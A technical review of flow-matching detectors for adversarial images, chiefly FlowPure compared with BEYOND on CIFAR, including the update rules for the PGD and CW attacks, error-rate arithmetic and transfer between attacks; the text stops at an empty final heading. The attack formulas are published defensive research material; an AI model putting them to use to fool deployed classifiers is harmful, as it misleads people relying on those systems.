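# Detecting adversarial examples with statistics from generative flow models

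## Adversarial examples, flow models and how a detector is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In the usual case, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes its pixels too faintly for a person to notice, and the network then mislabels it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a large commercial-grade image network fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The problem also affects other kinds of input. For example, a malware file with a few harmless edits can be classified as benign and still do its damage.

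One defence against adversarial examples is to detect them before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. A detector computes a detection score for each input and flags the input if the score is too high. Flow-based detectors compute this score using a generative flow model, a neural network that learns to turn samples from one probability distribution into samples from another, such as random noise into natural images. The hope is that attacked images will get unusual scores from a model that has learned what ordinary images look like, or how attacked images differ from them.

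### Two ways to change an image

Let C(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an image x, and let y be the correct label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an image x' close to x with C(x') ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t and looks for an x' close to x with C(x') = t. The two attacks that recur throughout this literature use different distances to measure closeness.

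With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. A limit on it lets an attack change every pixel by up to that limit. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so it depends on the changes to all the pixels together. The largest change an attack may make, in the chosen norm, is its perturbation budget, written ε. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such norm matches human perception perfectly. Researchers use these norms because they are easy to state and to optimise against.

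The PGD attack (projected gradient descent) fixes an L-infinity budget and does as much harm as it can within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Each step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\right)$$

where L is the classifier's loss on the correct label, the gradient shows how each pixel value affects that loss, and α is the step size. Every value moves by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. How many steps it takes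 depends on the target, though: according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong PGD attack may need thousands of iterations before it gives an accurate estimate of robustness.

The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, turns the problem round. It demands a wrong label and then looks for the smallest L2 change δ that produces one:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

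Here Z are the raw class scores, which the classifier later converts to probabilities, and f measures how far the score of the target class t is below the highest score among the other classes. The constant κ sets how confident the wrong answer must be. At κ = 0, the usual setting, f reaches its minimum as soon as the target class matches that highest score, and the optimiser can then lower the objective only by shrinking δ. A binary search finds a small value of c for which the attack still succeeds. The resulting adversarial example is just across the classifier's decision boundary. PGD can go further past the boundary because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

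The difference can be roughly estimated on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. A common PGD budget is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. If every value changed by that much, the total change would have an L2 length of about 1.74. For CW on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports an average L2 length of 0.21, roughly an eighth as much. Spread evenly, that is about one intensity level out of 255 per value. The ratio is only a rough guide because 1.74 is the maximum for PGD, which may change some values by less than the budget allows.

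CW changes an image less than PGD but does just as much harm. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) ran both attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 95.81% of clean images. PGD with ten steps and a budget of 8/255 cut its accuracy to 0.04%, and CW cut it to zero. They describe PGD changes as larger and more evenly distributed, and CW changes as smaller but highly specialised. PGD should therefore be much easier than CW to detect with a score that grows with the size of the change.

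### What a detector does and leaves undone

A robust classifier is meant to give the right label even under attack. Mądry and colleagues train one by solving a min-max problem. An inner attack searches for the worst change to the input within the allowed limit, and an outer training step adjusts the network to classify that worst case correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network still reached only 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

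A purifier leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to clean the input first. DiffPure, for example, adds random noise to obscure the attacker's pattern, then removes the noise with a generative model. In Collaert and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy under PGD back to 89.10% when the attacker did not know about the purifier. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95.81% to 89.99%, because the added noise also destroys some real detail.

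A detector only decides whether to let an input through. It does not change the input or the classifier, so clean images that pass keep the label they would have had without it. It does not provide a correct label for the inputs it stops, and each false alarm rejects or delays a legitimate input. Someone has to decide what to do with flagged inputs, which is easier when a person can review them than in a self-driving car.

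Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued early on, in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, that adversarial examples should be detectable because they must follow a different distribution from the training data. Otherwise, the classifier would label them correctly. They supported this with a statistical test that could distinguish a batch of about 50 adversarial inputs from ordinary data. The test cannot identify individual adversarial inputs, so they also gave the classifier an extra output class and trained it to put adversarial inputs there. It did so more than 80% of the time on two of three datasets. They acknowledge in a footnote that newer optimisation-based attacks get past the method.

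I think the argument is weaker than it looks at first, but it is a reasonable place to start.

It shows at most that some difference exists. Only experiments can show whether a given score detects that difference from a single input at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

### Flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that turns samples from a complicated distribution into samples from a simple one. For a one-dimensional example, if x follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, then z = (x − 3)/2 follows the standard normal distribution, and x = 3 + 2z reverses the step. A normalizing flow does the same with a learned function in thousands of dimensions. It can generate an image from a noise vector or recover the noise vector that would have produced a given image. Because the function is invertible, the model can also compute an exact likelihood for every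 input, which some detectors use as their score.

The original normalizing flows, as Tong, Fatras and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Generalizing Flow-Based Generative Models with Minibatch Optimal Transport*, explain, stack a fixed series of invertible modules. A continuous normalizing flow replaces the stack with a differential equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x,t)$$

The network v is a velocity field. For any position x and any time t between 0 and 1, it gives the direction and speed at which a sample there should move. To generate an image, a sampler starts from a source sample at t = 0 and moves it in many small steps until t = 1. Each step of length h adds h · v(x,t) to the current position. Solving the equation dx/dt = v(x,t) backwards from the image recovers the starting point.

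Researchers at first trained these models by maximising the likelihood of the data, which meant solving the differential equation over and over during training. Flow matching avoids that. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, set out the simplest recipe. Draw a source sample x_0, a data sample x_1 and a random time t, and mark the point that lies a fraction t of the way along the straight line between the samples:

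$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

A sample moving along this line has the constant velocity x_1 − x_0. Training consists of asking the network for its velocity at x_t and penalising the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v(x_t,t) - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2$$

Many such lines pass through or near the same point, each with its own displacement, and the network can give only one answer there. Squared error favours the average, so the ideal velocity is the expected value of x_1 − x_0 among all pairs whose line passes through x at time t. On a straight path this average has a form that helps in reading velocity scores:

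$$v^*(x,t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_t = x] - x}{1-t}$$

The numerator is the best guess at the clean endpoint minus the current position, and the denominator is the time left to get there. Because the denominator approaches zero as t approaches 1, the ideal velocity may grow without bound, so *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) stops the flow slightly before t = 1.

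The source can be any distribution one can sample from, not only noise, as Tong and colleagues stress. Lipman and colleagues add that source and target samples may come in matched pairs, such as a blurry image and its sharp version. Flow-based detectors differ in their choice of source, and the formula shows why this choice matters.

If the source is Gaussian noise drawn independently of the data, the position at t = 0 gives no information about which image lies at the other end, so the best guess is the average of all images. The velocity there measures only how far the input is from that average. A detector built on such a flow therefore has to evaluate it at later times, usually after mixing some noise into the input. If the source instead consists of attacked images, each paired with its clean original, the ideal velocity at t = 0 is the model's estimate of the correction that would undo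 the attack. Collaert and colleagues use the squared length of this velocity as their score.

### What the detector has seen, and what the attacker knows

An attack-trained detector learns from examples made by a particular attack. The paired flow described above is one, and so is the extra output class of Grosse and colleagues. A clean-trained detector learns only from ordinary data and flags inputs that look unusual. *Flow Mismatching* (2026), a recent example from the neighbouring field of anomaly detection, looks for discrepancies in the velocity field of a flow with a Gaussian source. Attack-trained detectors have an advantage on the attack they were trained on. Their performance on other attacks is called transfer, and a result without a transfer test is weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who can choose a different attack.

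Attackers also differ in what they know. A detector-blind attacker has full access to the classifier, including its weights and gradients, but does not know that a detector or purifier is present. Collaert and colleagues defend this as the realistic case, since many deployed systems use classifiers whose weights anyone can download. A detector-aware attacker knows the defence and optimises against it too. If s(x) is the detection score and τ the level that sets off the alarm, this attacker wants a small change δ that satisfies two conditions at once:

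$$C(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad s(x+\delta) \leq \tau$$

A detection score computed by a neural network usually has its own gradients, which an attacker can follow just as PGD follows the classifier's. The common label "white-box" does not show whether a paper tested such an attacker, because it also covers attackers who have full access to the classifier but don't target the detector.

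### From scores to error rates

Running a detector on many clean and many adversarial inputs gives two distributions of scores. If they do not overlap, a threshold between them separates the groups perfectly. Usually they overlap, so moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs above the threshold, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs above it. As the threshold falls from the highest scores to the lowest, both rates rise from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR across these thresholds.

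The area under that curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the score does distinguish the two groups, but clean inputs tend to score higher. This is a concern for detectors trained on clean data. *FlowGuard* (2026), which applies flow matching to model-stealing attacks, cautions that the direction of a likelihood score needs calibration for the particular data and model. Choosing the direction after looking at adversarial examples is, strictly speaking, using knowledge of the attack.

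AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use because they flag half of all clean inputs. The TPR at a fixed FPR instead measures the share of adversarial inputs the detector catches at one usable threshold, such as the one that wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. Collaert and colleagues report the TPR at FPRs of 5%, 3% and 1% alongside the AUC.

AUC and TPR at 1% FPR can give very different impressions of the same detector. Suppose clean and adversarial scores both follow normal distributions with variance 1, and the adversarial mean is higher by d. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A 1% FPR puts the threshold 2.33 above the clean mean, which gives a TPR of Φ(d − 2.33).

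| Distance between means (d) | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% |

With an AUC of 0.92, this detector still misses nearly two thirds of adversarial inputs at a 1% FPR. Real scores are rarely distributed this neatly. If a few percent of clean images have very high scores, perhaps because they are unusual photographs, the threshold for a 1% FPR must be higher than most of those scores, and the TPR can drop sharply while the AUC barely changes.

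Even a detector with a high TPR at a low FPR can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If 1,000 of a million inputs are adversarial, a detector with a 99% TPR at a 1% FPR catches 990 of them but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 clean inputs. Only 990 of its 10,980 alarms, or about 9%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

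For half of the alarms to be real at that rate of attack, the detector would need the same TPR at an FPR of about 0.1%. At that FPR, about ten of CIFAR-10's 10,000 clean test images would score above the threshold, too few to measure the rate very precisely.

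## Velocity scores learned from examples of one attack

FlowPure is mainly a purifier. Its use as a detector is a by-product, and Collaert and colleagues call its detection results preliminary. The detection score, the squared length of the velocity at t = 0, should be large for an attacked image and close to zero for a clean one.

The version described here learns from examples of one attack, either PGD or CW, and adds no randomness. A Gaussian variant, which learns from noisy images instead of attacked ones, is discussed later with the clean-trained detectors.

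### Training on pairs

Training needs clean images, a classifier to attack and a velocity network. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a clean image x_clean, draw the attack's settings at random and run the attack on the classifier to get x_adv.
2. Draw a time t between 0 and 1 and mix the two images: x_t = (1 − t) x_adv + t x_clean.
3. Compare the network's velocity at x_t with x_clean − x_adv, and adjust the network to reduce the squared error.

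This is ordinary flow matching with paired samples, so the target in step 3 is exactly the attacker's change with its sign reversed. (Collaert and colleagues write the target the other way round, as x_adv − x_clean. With their sampling rule that would move images away from the clean ones, so it is presumably a slip. The score squares the velocity, so the sign makes no difference to it.)

For the PGD model, the budget ε varies uniformly between 0 and 0.05, while the attack always takes ten steps of size 2/255. The upper limit, about 12.75/255, is well above the common test budget of 8/255. Budgets near zero produce training images that need almost no correction, so the network has to learn to leave clean images nearly unchanged. If every training image had a perturbation of 8/255, the network would never be trained on a nearly clean image at t = 0, and it could keep its error low by predicting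 a sizeable correction for every input.

Many of these weakly attacked images probably don't fool the classifier. The network receives no labels and no output from the classifier, so it learns what the attack does to pixels, not whether the attack succeeds. A failed attack should therefore raise the score about as much as a successful one of the same size and kind. This is arguably useful, because an operator may want to know about failed attempts too.

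Training the CW model involves more compromises. The number of optimisation steps varies from 1 to 50, the constant c from 0 to 2, the confidence κ from 0 to 1 and the learning rate from 0 to 0.2. Collaert and colleagues leave out the binary search for c because it would take too long, and they keep optimising after the label has changed to get more varied patterns. At test time they run the full attack, with nine rounds of binary search starting from c = 0.001, 50 steps of size 0.01 and κ = 0. Unlike the test attack, the training attack doesn't search for the smallest change and often requires a more confident wrong answer, so its perturbations are probably larger than those the detector has to find at test time.

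Both models use DDPM++, a network architecture from diffusion model research, and train for 300,000 iterations on batches of 64 images. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, an iteration takes 0.91 seconds with PGD and 5.52 seconds with CW, most of it spent running the attack. Training therefore takes about three days with PGD and nineteen with CW. Collaert and colleagues point out that the attacked images depend only on the classifier, so one could generate them before training.

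Scoring an input is cheap by comparison. The detector evaluates the network once, at t = 0:

$$s(x) = \|v(x,0)\|_2^2$$

Purification takes ten network evaluations, and purifying and classifying a batch takes 1.20 seconds. The evaluations account for most of that time, so scoring a batch should take a little over a tenth of a second.

### What the score estimates

Write the input as x = x_clean + δ, where δ is the perturbation. At t = 0 the training target is −δ. Squared error again favours the average, here the average over all the perturbations that could have produced x, which gives

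$$v^*(x,0) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid x], \qquad s^*(x) = \left\|\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid x]\right\|^2$$

The ideal score is the squared size of the expected correction, so the averaging comes before the squaring. If it is clear from the image that the attack changed a pixel value by 0.03, but an increase and a decrease are equally likely, the expected correction is zero and that pixel adds nothing to the score. Averaged over the training distribution, the ideal score equals the mean squared size of the perturbations minus that of the part the network cannot infer from the image.

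Collaert and colleagues instead argue that adversarial examples start with a higher velocity because they lie off the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that natural images occupy. The formula above shows when this explanation is right.

Consider a single direction in pixel space, meaning one pattern of light and dark that could be added to an image. Suppose that clean images vary along it with standard deviation s, that perturbations vary along it with standard deviation τ, and that the two are independent and normal with mean zero. If x now stands for the input's position along this direction, the expected perturbation is

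$$\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid x] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\, x$$

The fraction is a response factor. It gives the share of the input's deviation that the ideal model attributes to the attack. Even a clean image gets a positive score, because the model attributes part of its natural variation to an attack that never happened. What matters for detection is how much higher the score is on average for attacked images, and in this model the ratio works out at 1 + τ²/s². With τ = 0.03, close to a PGD budget of 8/255:

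| Natural variation (s) | Response factor | Mean attacked score ÷ mean clean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The manifold account corresponds to the limit s = 0. In this limit, clean images do not vary in that direction, the response factor is 1, and the score is the squared distance from the manifold. The score hardly changes when an image moves in a direction where natural images vary a lot, even if the move would change the label.

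In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so fine checkerboard-like patterns vary much less than broad shading. The attacks seem to leave much of their trace in the fine patterns. *FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on purifying attacked video, describes adversarial perturbations as typically high-frequency and the meaningful content of a video as mostly low-frequency.

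The manifold account is also misleading because the expectation E[δ | x] is over the perturbations that the attack produced in training. The score is therefore a poor measure of distance from natural images in general. For example, a photograph taken through a scratched lens may be far from anything in the training set, but training did not determine the velocity there, so it could be large or small.

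A clean image can also contain something that resembles a perturbation. When Collaert and colleagues purified attacked images with the PGD-trained flow, the results often lacked small artefacts present in the clean originals. They suggest that the same effect might explain why accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose slightly, from 95.81% to 96.00%. Removing artefacts is useful in a purifier, but it is likely to cause false alarms in a detector, because the velocity that removes the artefact also raises the score. Images from a noisy camera could therefore be a problem, though results on CIFAR can't show how serious it would be.

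The normal model is a simplification, because a real attack follows the classifier's gradient for the particular image, so δ depends on the image and may leave a recognisable pattern. The result v* = −E[δ | x] still holds because its derivation assumed nothing about the distribution of δ. Only the simple response factor depends on normality and independence, and a network that detects the attack's pattern can recover more of δ than the factor predicts.

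Even a perfectly trained flow need not give the best possible detection score. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector catches more attacks at a given FPR than one that uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the input among attacked images divided by its density among clean ones. In the normal model, the logarithm of that ratio is, up to a constant,

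$$\frac{\tau^2}{2 s^2 (\tau^2 + s^2)}\, x^2 \qquad \text{whereas the velocity score is} \qquad \left(\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\right)^2 x^2$$

Both weights are larger in directions where clean images vary little, but the first grows without limit as s shrinks, while the second never exceeds 1. If an attack shifts an input by 0.004 in a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.0004, the shift is ten standard deviations, which would be overwhelming evidence of tampering. Yet it adds at most 0.000016 to the velocity score, so random variation in other directions can easily hide it.

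### Why the size of the change matters so much

A PGD attack with budget ε can produce a total squared perturbation of at most 3,072 ε² over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. By comparison, the Fast Adaptive Boundary paper reports an average L2 change of 0.21 for CW.

| Attack | Squared size of perturbation |
|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | at most 0.19 |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | at most 0.76 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | at most 3.02 |
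| PGD, ε = 0.05 | at most 7.68 |
| CW, average L2 change of 0.21 | about 0.04 |

The CW figure is nearly 70 times smaller than the maximum for PGD at 8/255. A PGD attack would need a budget just under 1/255 to have a maximum that low. The CW measurement comes from a different classifier and different attack settings, so the perturbations in Collaert and colleagues' tests may be somewhat larger or smaller, but the difference is unlikely to close such a wide gap.

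These are sizes of the perturbation itself. The score is usually lower because the network recovers only part of δ, and a smaller part when the perturbation is small. A CW change of 0.21, spread evenly over the image, is about 0.0038 per value. If a model is trained on perturbations of that size, its response factor in the direction with s = 0.01 falls from 0.90 to 0.13, and the attacked score is on average 1.14 times the clean score instead of ten times.

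A 14% increase could be enough to detect the attack if clean scores varied little between images. With 1,000 independent directions like this one, random variation would give the clean score a standard deviation of about 4.5%, so the attack would shift the score by about three standard deviations. Real photographs vary far more, because some show a plain sky and others show grass or fur. If s differs by 10% between two photographs, their clean scores differ by about 20%, which is more than the 14% increase from the attack.

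The training loss adds to the difficulty because getting small corrections right barely reduces it. A training pair at the maximum PGD budget of 0.05 can contribute up to 7.68 to the squared error, while a pair at 1/255 can contribute at most 0.047, about 160 times less. Tang and colleagues describe a similar problem, "lazy learning", in which a network can reach a low pixel error and still leave much of the attack's pattern in place because attacked and clean inputs are nearly identical. On the CW perturbations in the table, a network that always predicted no change would have an error of only about 0.04 for the whole image.

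### The neighbour test that FlowPure had to beat

Collaert and colleagues compare their detector with one other, BEYOND, which they chose because it had consistently outperformed earlier methods. BEYOND, from *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is based on the observation that an attack tunes its perturbation to one exact image, so flipping the image or cropping it slightly removes much of the perturbation's effect.

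BEYOND makes 50 altered copies of each input, its "neighbours", by flipping, cropping, changing the colours and converting to greyscale. A second network then processes the input and its neighbours. This network has learned without labels to give similar internal representations to different versions of the same picture, and a small classification layer on top of it assigns labels. BEYOND counts two things:

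- how many neighbours get the same label from the second network as the original input got from the classifier under attack
- how many neighbours have a representation close to that of the input, as measured by the angle between the two vectors

BEYOND flags the input if either count is too low. If an attack makes the classifier label a truck as a ship, the second network will probably still label most of the flipped and cropped copies as trucks, so the first count will be low.

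For the second count, He and colleagues give a short argument. Let r(x) be the representation of an image, J its matrix of derivatives, and W an alteration such as a crop, which they treat as linear. Training has made r(Wx) close to r(x) for clean images. To first order, the gap between an attacked image and its altered copy is then

$$r(x+\delta) - r(W(x+\delta)) \approx J\delta - JW\delta$$

and its length is at least the difference between ‖Jδ‖ and ‖JWδ‖. If the alteration blunts the perturbation, the second of these is much smaller than the first, and the gap is large. That it does so is an assumption, which He and colleagues support with earlier studies of data augmentation, and so the argument explains the method more than it proves that it works.

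BEYOND is trained on clean images, and its thresholds are set using clean images alone. He and colleagues reported the following results from their own tests, in which attackers did not know about the detector. The AUCs come from the published paper, and the TPRs come from the preprint of *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022).

| Dataset | Attack | AUC (2024) | TPR at 5% FPR (2022) |
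|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 96.5% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 98.2% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 97.3% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CW | 97.9% | 92.0% |

BEYOND did better on CW than on PGD, the reverse of what one would expect from a velocity score. But according to the preprint, all the attacks behind these TPRs, including CW, ran under an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Collaert and colleagues use the version of CW that looks for the smallest L2 perturbation, so the CW rows don't show how well BEYOND would do on their test.

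### The detection results

Collaert and colleagues trained separate flows on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The classifier under attack was a WideResNet-28, a widely used image network, which correctly classified 80.73% of clean CIFAR-100 images. The attacker was detector-blind and used PGD with a default budget of 8/255, and with other budgets for the comparison with BEYOND. They reimplemented BEYOND from He and colleagues' pseudocode, with 50 neighbours and the same pretrained second networks.

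With the PGD-trained flow, PGD inputs scored well above clean ones on both datasets. Collaert and colleagues say the two sets of scores do not overlap at all, but they call detection "near-perfect". Detection improved as the perturbation budget ε grew. This fits the arithmetic above, since doubling ε quadruples the largest possible squared perturbation while the scores of clean images stay the same. BEYOND was worse at every budget they tested, with a lower AUC and a much lower TPR at low FPRs, and its results levelled off or fell slightly at larger budgets.

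CW inputs were much harder to detect. Even with the CW-trained flow, their scores overlapped noticeably with those of clean images, which Collaert and colleagues attribute to the smaller perturbations. BEYOND generally detected CW inputs better, except at very low false positive rates on CIFAR-100, where FlowPure detected more of them.

Collaert and colleagues show the AUCs, TPRs and score distributions only as plots, and their text describes the results without numbers, so exact figures aren't available. This matters little for PGD, where the separation is close to complete, but more for CW, where "overlap" could mean an AUC of 0.95 or a much worse 0.75.

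The two methods seem to fail in different cases because the velocity score depends on how large a change the flow infers, while BEYOND's label count depends on how the change affects the classifier's label. A CW perturbation is tiny but still changes that label, and the second network's labels for the altered copies can still differ from the classifier's. A larger PGD budget makes the perturbation easier to detect with the flow, but it doesn't make the label error any larger, and it may start to disturb the second network as well.

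The exception on CIFAR-100 may come from the second network's mistakes. In He and colleagues' preprint, that network labelled 66.04% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, while the WideResNet-28 classifier labelled 80.73% correctly. If those accuracies carry over to Collaert and colleagues' set-up, the classifier is right and the second network wrong on at least 14.7% of clean images. Many of these images will have few neighbours that share the classifier's label, just as an attacked image does. For BEYOND to flag only 1% of clean images, its threshold must be so low that most of these images pass, and many attacked images then pass too. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives at least 5.1%, so the problem should be milder there.

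FlowPure had an important advantage in this comparison because its PGD detector was trained on PGD attacks against the same classifier, with budgets that covered the usual test setting, while BEYOND was trained without any adversarial examples. This makes FlowPure's win on PGD less impressive and its loss on CW more informative.

A fairer baseline would be a plain network trained to tell the same attacked and clean images apart. Grosse and colleagues' extra output class was an early version of this approach. Such a network learns to separate the two groups directly, whereas the flow learns to predict pixel corrections and separates them only as a side effect. Collaert and colleagues don't include this baseline, so their experiment can't show whether the flow improves detection beyond what any detector would gain from the same training examples. The flow does have a practical advantage, since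 the network that flags an image can also try to repair it.

On CIFAR-100, the flow that better detects the attack it was trained on is, surprisingly, worse at purifying it. The PGD-trained flow detects PGD inputs almost perfectly, but after purification the classifier labels only 52.90% of them correctly. The CW-trained flow has trouble detecting CW inputs, but purification restores accuracy on them to 75.51%, not far below the classifier's 80.73% on clean images.

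The geometry of the attacks probably explains this. Detection needs only a long velocity vector, whereas purification needs one that points in the right direction. A PGD perturbation at 8/255 can push an image so far into the wrong class that a partial correction leaves it there. A CW example sits just across the decision boundary, so the flow's correction may be long enough to bring it back but too short to distinguish its score from those of clean images.

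### Other flow-matching detectors

No one appears to have published an independent replication of Collaert and colleagues' detection results by October 2026. Several other detectors use velocities from flow matching, but most detect anomalies rather than attacks. *Flow Mismatching* describes two of these. One uses a simplified form of the velocity norm to detect unusual events in high-energy physics in real time, and the other detects anomalies in tabular data by measuring how far a single step departs from an expected path. Neither has to detect inputs that an attacker has changed as little as possible.

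The most similar method is the video purifier of Tang and colleagues, which also works as a detector. They worried that a flow trained directly from attacked to clean video would learn a shortcut, so during training they use a random mask to keep between 20% and 60% of the values in an attacked video and replace the rest with Gaussian noise. The flow then learns to turn this mixture into the clean video.

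On the human-action video datasets UCF-101 and HMDB-51, the purifier restored accuracy to more than 87% under PGD and more than 89% under CW. As on CIFAR, it detected PGD better than CW, with AUCs of 0.98 and 0.79, and the CW scores partly overlapped with the clean ones.

It is related evidence more than a replication, because the mask changes what the velocity means. The squared correction averages at least 1 where noise has replaced a value, but is at most 0.001 where the mask has kept a value under a PGD attack of 8/255. The ideal velocity at t = 0 therefore mostly fills in missing content, and the simple result −E[δ | x] no longer applies.

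If the scores followed the equal-variance normal model from the previous section, then at a 1% FPR, an AUC of 0.98 would mean catching about 72% of PGD attacks, and an AUC of 0.79 would mean catching about 12% of CW attacks.

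## What happens when the attack differs from the training attack

FlowPure's velocity score only partly fits the usual expectation that a detector trained on one attack will do badly on others. Rojas (2025) gives an example of that expectation in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, writing that detectors trained on labelled attacks often fail on attacks of other types.

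Collaert and colleagues trained one flow on PGD examples and another on CW examples, then used each to score both kinds of example. The attacker was unaware of the detector in every test.

| Flow trained on | Scores of PGD inputs | Scores of CW inputs |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | no overlap with clean scores | overlap with clean scores |
| CW | well separated from clean scores | overlap with clean scores |

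The CW-trained flow detects PGD inputs well even though its training data contained none. CW inputs are hard to detect with either flow, so the difficulty seems to come from the CW attack itself more than from a mismatch with the training data. Without AUCs, it is unclear whether training on CW reduced the overlap.

Purification with the same flows gives a different picture. The percentages are the classifier's accuracy on attacked images after purification.

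| Dataset | Flow trained on | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92.23% | 91.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 87.33% | 94.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 52.90% | 66.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | CW | 28.67% | 75.51% |

On CIFAR-100, the PGD-trained flow scores 8.8 percentage points lower than the CW-trained flow under CW, and the CW-trained flow scores 24.2 points lower than the PGD-trained flow under PGD. The gaps are smaller on CIFAR-10, at 2.9 and 4.9 points. PGD is therefore the better training attack for a purifier that has to handle both, but the CW-trained flow is the one that detects its unfamiliar attack well.

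Collaert and colleagues suggest that the flow learns a more general correction from PGD changes because they are larger and more evenly distributed, while CW changes are too specialised. That may be right about purification, but it doesn't explain why the CW-trained flow detects PGD inputs so well.

### Why the score transfers when the correction does not

This is again probably because detection only requires the velocity to be large, while purification requires it to be accurate. The normal model from the previous section makes this more precise.

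There, s and τ are the standard deviations of clean images and training perturbations along one direction in pixel space, and r = τ²/(τ² + s²) is the response factor. Now suppose that the test attack has a different standard deviation, τ_test. The mean score is r²s² for clean inputs and r²(s² + τ_test²) for attacked ones, so their ratio is

$$\frac{r^2\,(s^2 + \tau_{\text{test}}^2)}{r^2\, s^2} = 1 + \frac{\tau_{\text{test}}^2}{s^2}$$

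The response factor r cancels, and so does the size of the training perturbations. A flow trained on small perturbations gives every input a lower score than a flow trained on large ones, but in this single direction both flows rank inputs in the same order.

Purification does depend on the training size. Solving the flow's differential equation from t = 0 to t = 1 in the same model multiplies the input's position along the direction by

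$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \tau^2}}$$

With s = 0.01, a flow trained at τ = 0.03, close to a PGD budget of 8/255, removes 68% of the attacker's shift. A flow trained at τ = 0.0038, about the size of a CW change, removes less than 7%. That small correction could move a CW example back across a nearby decision boundary, but it would probably leave a PGD example deep inside the wrong class.

Real images vary in thousands of directions, and the training attack affects the ranking by changing how much weight each direction gets. A direction with s = 0.01 gets 3.2 times the weight of one with s = 0.03 if the flow trained at τ = 0.03, and 64 times the weight if it trained at τ = 0.0038. The ideal ratio for detecting a perturbation of 0.03, based on the likelihood ratio, is about 16. The first flow's ratio is about five times too low and the CW-trained flow's is about four times too high, so the CW-trained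 flow is slightly closer to the ideal in this example.

This describes perfectly trained flows. Training penalizes a real network only slightly for getting tiny corrections wrong, and PGD inputs could lie outside the range that a CW-trained network has learned to handle. The CW training attack may have helped here, because its perturbations were probably larger than those of the CW attack at test time.

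### Attacks that neither flow has seen

Collaert and colleagues tested detection only on PGD and CW, so we can only guess how the velocity score would respond to other attacks, using perturbation size as a rough guide. For example, if PGD ran under an L2 limit of 0.5, a common choice on CIFAR-10, the squared size of its perturbation would be at most 0.25, compared with about 0.04 for CW and at most 3.02 for the usual PGD attack at 8/255. The L2 version should then be easier to detect than CW and harder to detect than the usual PGD.

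The effect of Square, an attack that uses no gradients, on the score is harder to predict. Square changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. It can change most pixels by the maximum allowed amount, which should raise the score. But its patches are uniform in colour, so more of the change falls in broad patterns, where natural images vary a lot and the flow responds weakly.

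### Other detectors on unfamiliar attacks

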